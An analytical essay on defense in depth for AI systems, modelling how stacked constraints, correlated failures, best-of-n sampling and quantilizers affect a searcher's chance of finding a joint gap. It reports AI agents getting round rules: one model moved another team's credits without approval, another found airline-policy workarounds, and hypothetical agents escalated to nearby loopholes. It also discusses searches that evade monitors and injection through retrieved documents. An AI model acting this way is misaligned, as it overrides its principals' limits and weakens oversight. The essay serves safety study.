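# Do stacked constraints still raise costs for bounded optimizers?

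## The argument and the terms it uses

Defense in depth is the practice of placing several safeguards against the same harm, so that anyone trying to cause it must get past all of them. The idea passed from military planning into computer security, and AI developers now also rely on it when they combine written rules for a model with filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on its tools, and monitors that watch its behavior. Layering helps against accidents because separate safeguards seldom fail at the same time by chance. The case is harder to make against an attacker, or an AI agent (a program that acts through tools with little supervision) pursuing its goal in a way its owners would reject, because either will search for gaps in the safeguards. Defenders of layering answer that more safeguards make this search take more time and effort, which gives somebody a chance to step in. Few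 of them estimate how much each safeguard adds, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### Three prohibitions and what they miss

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its cloud-computing account and tells it to cut the monthly bill by a fifth. It also forbids the agent to delete customer data, switch off backups, or charge costs to another team's budget. Each prohibition is a constraint, or layer, meaning any check that an action must pass. The term also covers formal specifications, filters, software defenses, monitors and sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what a program can touch). A stack is a set of constraints, all of which an action must pass to succeed.

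The company wants savings without harm, but it has written rules against only three kinds of harm. Here are five harmful ways to save money and how each rule affects them.

| Harmful action | Customer-data rule | Backup rule | Other-budgets rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old customer records | stops it | lets it through | lets it through |
| Switch off the nightly backup | lets it through | stops it | lets it through |
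| Bill the storage to another team | lets it through | lets it through | stops it |
| Keep one live copy of each customer record instead of three | lets it through | lets it through | lets it through |
| Let the security software's license lapse | lets it through | lets it through | lets it through |

The gap of a constraint is the set of harmful actions it lets through, so each rule here has a gap of four actions. The joint gap is the set of harmful actions that every constraint in the stack lets through, here the last two rows. A constraint's pass rate is the share of harmful attempts, drawn from a stated distribution, that it lets through. If the agent picks among the five actions at random, each rule has a pass rate of 80% and the stack has one of 40%. If the agent has read the rules and picks only from the last two rows, the same stack has a pass rate of 100%.

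A bounded optimizer is a searcher with a finite budget of attempts, computing time, money or reasoning. Its search budget is how much of these it can use before it must stop or somebody stops it. In blind search, the searcher tries candidates at random and learns only whether each one satisfies the whole stack of constraints. In structured search, it narrows down the candidates using partial feedback (such as which constraint a candidate failed), a model of the constraints, or reasoning. Offline search takes place on a copy or a mental model of the constraints, so failed attempts never reach the real ones. The detection rate is the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt on the real constraints and traces it to the searcher.

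The cloud-bill agent is hypothetical, but a test in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents use unsanctioned means to reach their goals, is similar. The agents had to finish a task but were 500 credits short, and a transfer from another team needed the finance department's approval. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded the official route as blocked and left the credits alone. In another, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account and marked the problem as mitigated. A written rule that nothing enforces constrains only an agent that obeys it. The study selected these two runs for contrast, so they don't show how often either model behaves this way.

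### The nearest unblocked strategy

The worry about all such lists of prohibitions is named after *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Suppose an agent ranks plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X. Whatever made X score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the agent is likely to choose X′ next, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

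Arbital gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make humans happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. When the designers penalize heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalize all the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After they forbid the AI to drug anyone by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch, the AI goes back to harmless errands. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

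In Arbital's notation, the agent on round i has preferences Uᵢ and settles on a bad optimum Xᵢ. The designers add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives new preferences Uᵢ₊₁, and the agent behaves acceptably until it can conceive of more options. Then Uᵢ₊₁ has a new optimum Xᵢ₊₁, very close to Xᵢ and just outside what Pᵢ penalizes. Growth in capability triggers each new failure, so the designers may learn little about the next, more capable version from a patch that holds in testing.

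Arbital attaches three conditions to this argument. The agent must search for actions by some criterion, typically their consequences. The domain must be too rich for designers to list every plan close to the forbidden one, as they could in tic-tac-toe. The designers must also lack an exact statement of what they value in that domain, whereas chess programmers can define a won position. One commenter on the article thought it criticized too easy a target, because a system that maximizes a goal minus a list of exceptions seemed bound to fail and sensible people would build something else. The article favors listing approved strategies instead, and letting the AI act only within that cautious set.

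Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a more everyday version. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they soon need rules for shades as specific as mauve-turquoise. Armstrong hoped a robot could infer the general rule from the patches, though he later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post. A reader of the post gave a real example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required players to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors slowed the swap from 1982 on, and by Lenat's account their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One loophole let a damaged ship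 sink itself so that it would not hold back the fleet.

A more recent example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. In one benchmark, the model plays an airline agent whose policy forbids changes to basic-economy bookings. The model found two ways round this. It could cancel the ticket and book a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a cabin whose tickets allow changes, change the flight, and then downgrade again. The benchmark scored these as failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route legitimate, but adds that in other settings a clever path round a constraint could count as gaming the rules. It also prints the model's reasoning, in which the model goes through the policy's options one at a time and then combines two of them. The model did this search offline in a few lines of text, without needing any request to fail first.

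Anthropic found that the behavior disappeared once the policy's wording made clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. Rewording one rule worked where adding rules about cabins and cancellations might not have. But the model was trying to help customers within its instructions, so the fix is weak evidence about an agent that doesn't care what the policy is for.

### Putting a price on the loophole

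People who defend stacking can accept nearly all of this, because their argument only requires the joint gap to be hard to find, not empty. Security engineers call this difficulty the "work factor", which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975 as the work needed to get around a protection mechanism. A designer should compare it with the resources of the likely attacker. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million guesses a second against a stolen copy of the password file needs less than half a second.

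Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea of a "work factor" applied only imperfectly to computers. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, explains that intruders of the 1970s often got in by exploiting a flaw, which did not seem comparable to trying every key. Saltzer and Schroeder had similar doubts about "compromise recording", the keeping of records of attacks that the system fails to block, because an intruder who can change data may also change the record. Smith reports that both ideas have since become standard practice. Together they provide most of the case for stacking constraints, which is that an attacker's search then takes effort and leaves a trace. Smith also cautions that the effort is hard to compare across attacks. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but there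 is no obvious common unit for measuring them.

The forum writer titotal (2022), in *Chaining the evil genie*, applied the same thinking to AI. In the usual exchange, one person proposes a goal with a constraint, another finds a loophole through which an AI could still take over the world, and they repeat this until somebody gives up. Titotal argues that giving up relies on a hidden premise, the "unbeatability hypothesis", which holds that no number of constraints brings the chance of a takeover below some high level. If each loophole is harder to use than the last, the exchange looks more like debugging. An AI needs capability X to take over without constraints and some higher capability Y to do it under them, and the designers' job is to raise Y beyond what the systems they are building can do. A loophole can remain possible to use, as long as it is hard enough that the AI does better another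 way, ideally by doing its job.

His worked example is an AI that must build at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing a human death. Each constraint covers part of what the others miss. The cap on paperclips leaves the AI a motive to hide and gather power so that nobody can interrupt its work, but the deadline takes away the time for that. A deadline alone would permit self-replicating machines that keep running after the AI has shut down, but the ban on deaths rules those out. The example is a thought experiment, and titotal ranks the loopholes by difficulty from intuition. Commenters objected that people who write several constraints tend to leave the same blind spot in all of them (a correlated failure), and that limits this tight would also make the AI much less useful.

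Titotal's AI weighs a loophole against other uses of its effort and doesn't pursue it if the effort isn't worthwhile. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this kind of deterrence mathematically. The defender first commits to a level of spending on finding and repairing weaknesses. The attacker sees this and decides how much searching is worthwhile. The model then gives the cheapest mix of discovery and repair that deters the attacker.

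In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD (2025), argued both for and against layered defenses. A layer that probably cannot stop an attack may still delay it, raise the alarm and use up the attacker's resources, as outposts do against an invading army. But an intelligent adversary can probe every layer for its weakest point, and a sufficiently capable one gets through any number of weak layers with hardly any extra effort. Consumer firewalls and antivirus programs, for example, will not keep out a state that can exploit flaws nobody else knows about. Against such an attacker, OscarD would rather have one very secure layer. More layers also mean more parts that can interfere with one another and more surface to attack. One commenter likened weak layers to six children standing in a row before a tank. Another, speaking from safety engineering, saw no trade-off,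 since a second barrier is an addition to a good first one. OscarD replied that budgets are finite. The cases for and against layers differ mostly in how strong an attacker the reader has in mind.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, assumes a very strong adversary. He wrote in September 2025 that 99% is a failing grade in application security because an adversary will find the remaining 1%. That is right if the adversary gets enough tries and nobody interrupts, but defenders of stacking dispute that condition. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues instead that a designer whose system has begun looking for ways to outwit people has already failed, and compares adding barriers to fitting a toaster with a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* still allows barriers as a fallback, meant to ensure that a bad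 search finds nothing, and the case for stacking should be tested in that role.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for stacking runs as follows.

1. Joint gaps are rarer than single gaps. Each added constraint stops some harmful actions that the others let through.
2. Rarer gaps cost more to find, in attempts, computing time, money or reasoning.
3. A costlier search is more visible. It produces more failures and takes longer, which gives monitors more chances to notice it.
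4. People can stop a visible search in time, before it reaches the joint gap and does its harm.

Part of the claim about rarity is true by definition. The joint gap lies inside each constraint's individual gap, so adding a constraint cannot enlarge it if everything else stays the same. But the new constraint may not shrink it either. If the cloud company adds a rule against deleting customer invoices, that rule blocks only actions that the customer-data rule already blocked. Other things may also change when a constraint is added, as the wargame's directors discovered.

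The claim about cost can fail while rarity holds. If only one harmful action in a million passes the stack, a blind searcher would need many tries to find it, but the airline agent worked out a route by reading its policy. Visibility can also fail on its own, since a long and costly search on a private copy leaves nothing in the defender's logs. When the constraint is a penalty inside the agent's own goal, as in the Arbital and titotal examples, monitors may never see a plan that the agent considers and drops without trying it. Defenders may also lack time to respond, since an alert triggered on Friday night is of little use if the staff don't read it until Monday.

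Rarity and cost are enough to stop a searcher that runs out of budget, or one that finds honest work easier. The stronger conclusion, that stacking also helps against a searcher able and willing to search for as long as it takes, needs all four steps, because in that case the protection comes from somebody interrupting the search.

Even then, the conclusion is only that bypassing the constraints takes more effort. Both friction (constraints that make a bypass tedious) and hard barriers (constraints that make one impossible without a further, independent flaw) can support it. It can hold even if a joint gap exists and somebody will eventually find it. How much the extra effort helps depends on the agent's resources. If a third rule makes the search take ten times as much effort, it stops an agent that could have managed twice the original effort, but only delays one that could have managed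 a hundred times as much.

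## How much rarer a joint gap is than a single gap

The first step of the argument is that fewer harmful actions get past a whole stack than past any one layer. If the layers fail independently, meaning that an attempt that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next, the stack's pass rate is the product of the layers' pass rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions, in which case nine of the ten add nothing.

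*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same product rule to an insurance company's AI assistant. Suppose a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules. The model follows it 40% of the time, an input filter misses it 30% of the time, and an output filter misses it 50% of the time. The attack then gets through all three layers 6% of the time. The rates and the assumption that the layers fail independently are illustrative.

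### When layers miss the same attempts

Real layers usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Let r be the correlation between passing the first layer and passing the second, measured over the same set of harmful attempts. The share of attempts that pass both is then

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance of the two outcomes, which equals r times the product of their standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

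If two independent layers each let through 1% of attempts, 0.01% of attempts pass both. If the correlation r between the layers is 0.2, about 0.21% pass both, roughly twenty times as many. The second layer is still worth having because it stops about four-fifths of what gets past the first, but it would stop 99% if the layers were independent.

This problem remains even if the layers improve. If both have pass rate p, the second lets through a share p + r(1−p) of whatever passed the first. With r at 0.2, that share stays near 20% however small p becomes. Two layers with pass rates of 0.1% would together let through about 0.02%, which is 200 times the product rule's figure.

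Correlation can also be negative, and then the stack lets through fewer actions than the product rule predicts. Each of the three rules for the cloud-bill agent let through 80% of the listed actions, so the product rule would predict 51% for the stack, but the stack let through 40% because each rule stopped a different action. Designers who aim a new constraint at what the existing ones miss can therefore build a stack that lets through less than independent constraints would, at least for the harms they have thought of.

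### Why separate construction is not enough

Having separate teams build layers without talking to each other does not guarantee that the layers are independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

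Of all the programs that might have been written, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x, which measures how hard x is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate over all the inputs that arise in use is the average of θ². The product rule instead squares the average of θ. The first quantity exceeds the second by the variance of θ, so joint failures exceed the product, on average, unless every input is equally hard.

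Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. The two conditions are equally common, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't influence each other, but because they are always tossed under the same condition, both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The same reasoning applies to constraints if θ(x) is the share of possible layers that would let attempt x through. The average pass rate of a stack of n randomly drawn layers is then the average of θⁿ. How fast this falls as n grows depends on what the hard attempts are like, as the made-up comparison below shows. In the "hard attempts" column, 4.8% of attempts are hard, and each layer lets through about a fifth of the hard attempts and none of the others. In the "blind spot" column, 0.2% of attempts get past every possible layer,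 and each layer independently lets through 0.8% of the others.

| Layers | Independent | Hard attempts | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 500 |

Both correlated stacks have an r of about 0.2, so testing layers in pairs could not tell them apart. With ten layers, however, one stack is very good and the other is hardly better than it was with two. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

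Their worked example used programs that fail, on average, on one in 5,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs were harder than others, reaching that rate took seventeen programs. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. The result is also an average over many random selections of programs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs.

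Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, a practice that lowers the chance that several versions fail together. Each method then has its own θ, and the excess over the product becomes the covariance between the two θs. This covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

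For AI safeguards, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two examples of attempts that are hard for every layer to stop. An input that fools one model may also fool a second model from the same provider that is used to judge the first. If an input filter can't parse Telugu written in Latin script, the output filter probably can't either. A company that measured both filters on English attacks would overestimate how well the pair works in India.

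### What happened when people and AI agents wrote the same program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested independence on real programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

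Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

Their counts also give a figure for pairs, which is closer to what a two-layer stack needs. In the million tests, the average program failed 702 times and the average pair failed together 13 times, where independence would predict about 0.4. Requiring both programs to fail therefore made failure about 50 times rarer. This is far short of the nearly 2,000 times expected under independence, but it is still a substantial benefit from adding a second program.

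Many of the shared faults came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They also warned that they had tested only one fairly small problem and that the result might not apply to others.

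Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the vendor or the language did not reliably prevent this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

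Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that redundancy is useful. When they grouped the programs into every possible set of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the sets never failed. But at least 5% of the sets failed 419 times, the most of any set. This looks like the blind-spot column above. Once two programs in a set share a mistake, the third can't outvote them. A stack in which any single layer can block an action would do better here, because only one layer has to be correct.

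### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Researchers can't run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, so Dung and Mai looked for overlap by reasoning about how each safeguard works. They considered seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Four techniques differ mainly in the source of the training signal, which can be human ratings (human feedback), another AI's ratings (AI feedback), a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong generalization), or a human judge who watches two AIs argue (debate). In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger one on the results. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

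They then asked, for each of the 49 combinations, whether the technique depends on something the condition would remove. Human feedback, for example, requires people to recognize good answers, so it should fail once a model's work is too advanced for them to judge. Collusion between AIs doesn't threaten it, because no second AI gives the feedback. Their verdicts are below.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
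|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
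| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behavior in training generalizes dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would get much less than three layers' worth of protection. Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would make a better pair, since the only weakness they share in the table is dangerous generalization. They also advise researchers to favor techniques that fail in unusual ways, even over more reliable ones. The formula for two layers supports this. If the existing layer lets through 1% of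 attempts, adding an uncorrelated layer with a 5% pass rate lowers the combined pass rate to 0.05%, while adding one with a 1% pass rate and a correlation of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.21%.

We can't get a value for r from this analysis, though. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques could share a failure mode but rarely fail on the same occasion. They call the work exploratory and say that neither list is complete. Some verdicts are also inconsistent. For example, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion according to the table, but the text says it may be prone to both. Finally, the study covers ways of training a model and leaves out monitoring and other checks on a finished system, which make up most of the stacks discussed here. Dung and Mai suggest that such checks may be valuable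 additions because they work so differently from training techniques.

### Attempts that somebody chose

The programming experiments measured failures on random inputs, and a pass rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a program that fails on some set of inputs can be anywhere from perfectly reliable to useless, depending on how often those inputs arrive. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of operation, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes. An enemy who had found the straight-line mistake in the code could try to produce the inputs that trigger it instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

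For the insurance assistant, the figure varies widely with the kind of attack, even though the layers stay the same. Its three layers let through 6% of override attempts that users type themselves. When an attacker hides the instruction in a document the assistant will read, 42% get through, because the input filter doesn't check retrieved text. When a user asks for a file they have no right to see, all three layers let the request through every time, and only a check on access rights stops it. An average over the three kinds of attack would describe an attacker who picks among them at random, but a better-informed attacker would ask for the file.

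A searcher moves its attempts toward inputs where θ is high. If an input has a θ of 1, every possible layer lets it through, and its rarity among random inputs protects only against people who don't know about it. Inputs like this occur in practice. For example, several standard defenses happened not to apply to a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Rarity still matters against a searcher that has to guess, and the number of guesses it needs can be calculated. But you can't tell from failure rates in accidents or random tests how much guessing a particular searcher has to do.

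Physical security has a partial solution to this. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that a guard force that does very well against three trained attackers may be hopeless against ten. US regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat" (a number of attackers with stated capabilities) and test nuclear plants against mock assaults of that size. A pass rate for an AI safeguard similarly needs to be reported with who was attacking and what they knew.

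### Can an extra layer make things worse?

Bunn was replying to Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned that adding guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001 could make the facilities less secure. Sagan gave three reasons. Each new guard might be working for attackers, guards may slack off when they expect others to do the job, and an organization that feels better protected may take more risks.

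Sagan illustrated the slacking with a simple model. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force's effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn showed that the fall to zero depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100%. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn pointed out that some effects go the other way. For instance, guards who expect to be overrun may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. He read Sagan's article as a warning to think carefully about numbers,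 since Sagan had not recommended against hiring more guards.

Adding a prohibition cannot enlarge the joint gap if the set of possible actions and the existing constraints stay the same. Sagan's guards don't meet these conditions because adding a guard changes how the others behave.

Many safeguards on AI systems don't meet them either. A new monitor is itself software, and if it has access to passwords or logs, an attacker who takes it over can do things that were impossible before. People may also relax the older layers. Suppose a company has a filter that lets through 1% of attacks and adds an independent one that lets through 20%. Together they should let through 0.2%. But if users complain about blocked requests and the staff loosen the first filter until it lets through 6%, the pair lets through 1.2%, which is worse than the original filter alone. The company can catch this by running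 the same set of attacks against the whole system before and after the change.

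## What a fixed search budget finds when gaps are rare

Rarity protects best against a searcher who can only guess. If rarer gaps take more searching to find, as the second step of the argument claims, the effect should be clearest in blind search, where simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much protection each layer adds.

Suppose the searcher draws candidate actions at random from a fixed base distribution. Let e be the chance that one draw lands in the joint gap, meaning that it is harmful and can pass every layer. For an attacker who tries only harmful actions, e is the stack's pass rate. An agent whose candidates are mostly ordinary work has a lower e.

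At least one of n draws lands in the joint gap with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This is at most ne, because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The first success takes 1/e draws on average. A searcher who never repeats a failed candidate needs fewer draws, but if all candidates are equally likely, this at most halves the average.

Three independent layers that each let through 1% of harmful attempts together let through one in a million. An attacker then has a 0.1% chance of success with a thousand tries, about 10% with 100,000, and 63% with a million. A fourth such layer reduces the chance with a million tries to 1%.

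### What a layer is worth in bits

The pass rates of independent layers multiply, so their logarithms add. A layer with pass rate p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, and each doubling of a blind searcher's budget offsets one bit. A layer that stops half of all attempts is worth one bit, and a layer with a 1% pass rate is worth 6.6. To regain its earlier chance of success after a defender adds the 1% layer, the searcher must multiply its budget by 100, which is 6.6 doublings.

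The insurance assistant's three layers together let through 6% of typed override attempts, so a user typing such attempts at random would succeed after 17 tries on average. That pass rate is equivalent to about four bits. Measuring filters in bits also makes it easier to compare ways of spending a security budget. Halving an existing filter's pass rate adds one bit, and so does adding an independent filter that catches only half of what reaches it.

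Correlated layers are worth less. With a correlation of 0.2, a second 1% layer adds 2.3 bits instead of 6.6.

### Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling, which AI developers use for ordinary purposes, is very similar to blind search. A model produces n answers, a reward function scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. If harmful actions that pass the stack happen to score well, this amounts to a search for the joint gap.

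*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer y. Let F be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

The difference F − F⁻ is the probability of y under the base distribution. The expression factors into this difference times a sum of n terms, each at most 1. So no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, whatever the reward function is. The joint gap's share rises from e to at most ne, the same limit as for blind search.

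### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed an agent called a quantilizer around a similar limit while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, most theories of rational agents assume an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility. That action may be a disaster if the utility function leaves out something people care about. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

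To see why this limits the damage, take q = 0.1. The quantilizer ranks all the actions and keeps the best ones until they make up 10% of the base distribution. It then draws one of those in proportion to its original probability. Each kept action is now ten times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the quantilizer lands in the joint gap with probability at most e/q, even if every action in the gap ranks at the top.

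Taylor stated the result in terms of expected cost. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from the base, and one that uses the top 1% at most a hundred times. The bound for the joint gap is the case where an action has a cost of 1 if it lies in the gap and 0 otherwise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Picking at random is very likely safe, but an agent that optimizes as hard as it can may end up choosing only among bad apples.

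With the three-layer stack and q = 0.001, the bound is 0.1%. The quantilizer has used about ten bits of selection, compared with the stack's twenty. If its designers lower q to get better results, the bound rises to 1% at q = 0.0001 and 10% at 0.00001. At one in a million, q equals e and the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits anything. The agent might still behave well, but only if harmless actions rank higher than those in the gap. That is doubtful for the cloud-bill agent, since letting a software license lapse saves money with almost no work.

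*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through Taylor's other results. If any action could cause harm that the utility function overlooks, no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer with the same limit on how much likelier it makes each action. An agent that maximizes its utility minus a penalty for unusual actions has no such guarantee, because it still settles on a single action, which could be the harmful one.

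According to the post, quantilizing suits problems where an action may be much worse than it looks but not much better, and where the people whose behavior forms the base don't often cause the harm themselves. As q shrinks, the worst-case hidden loss grows in proportion to 1/q. The gain in measured performance has to grow at least as fast, so quantilizing beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. The post leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

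MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound also gives less protection when an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps and the base distribution gives each a 1% chance, so the whole plan has a one-in-a-million chance. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans with q = 0.01 chooses the harmful plan at most 0.01% of the time. But if it ranks single steps, also with q = 0.01, the harmful step can make up the entire top 1% each time, and the agent may be certain to carry out the plan. For a long task, q therefore has to apply to the task as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents that learn from rewards and lists as an open question how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

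### When only the average shift is limited

Developers have more often used a different limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to score well on a reward function learned from people's judgments, and they usually also penalize it for moving away from the original model. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, then averaging these logarithms over the trained model's own actions. The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

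Suppose a policy (a rule for choosing actions) stays within K nats of the base and lands in the joint gap with probability a. If we sort all actions into those inside the gap and those outside it, the KL divergence between the two sorted distributions cannot be larger than the original, so

a ln(a/e) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − e)) ≤ K

The left side can be rewritten as a ln(1/e), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of an event with probability a. That entropy is at most ln 2, the value for a fair coin. Therefore

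a ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/e)

This bound depends on the gap's rarity only logarithmically, so it is much weaker than ne or e/q. With K = 5 nats and e = one in a million, the bound is 5.69 divided by 13.82, or about 41%.

A policy can get that close by acting like the base 59% of the time and going straight to the joint gap the other 41%. This makes actions in the gap about 410,000 times as likely as under the base. The natural logarithm of 410,000 is 12.9, and since 41% of actions are in the gap, they add 5.3 nats to the KL divergence from the base. Other actions become less likely, which subtracts 0.3 and leaves 5.0.

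With the same five nats, best-of-n sampling finds a one-in-a-million gap only a thousandth as often as the policy that aims at it. Earlier researchers had treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound and can be far too high. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many samples are drawn. The formula reaches five nats when n is about 400, and 400 samples have about a 0.04% chance of finding the gap.

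The table gives the upper limits for different numbers of independent 1% layers, where all the candidates are harmful attempts.

| Layers | Best of 400 samples | Quantilizer, top 0.1% | Any policy within 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 6 | 4 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 21% |

Going from three layers to six makes success a million times rarer for the first two kinds of search, but only halves the limit for the third.

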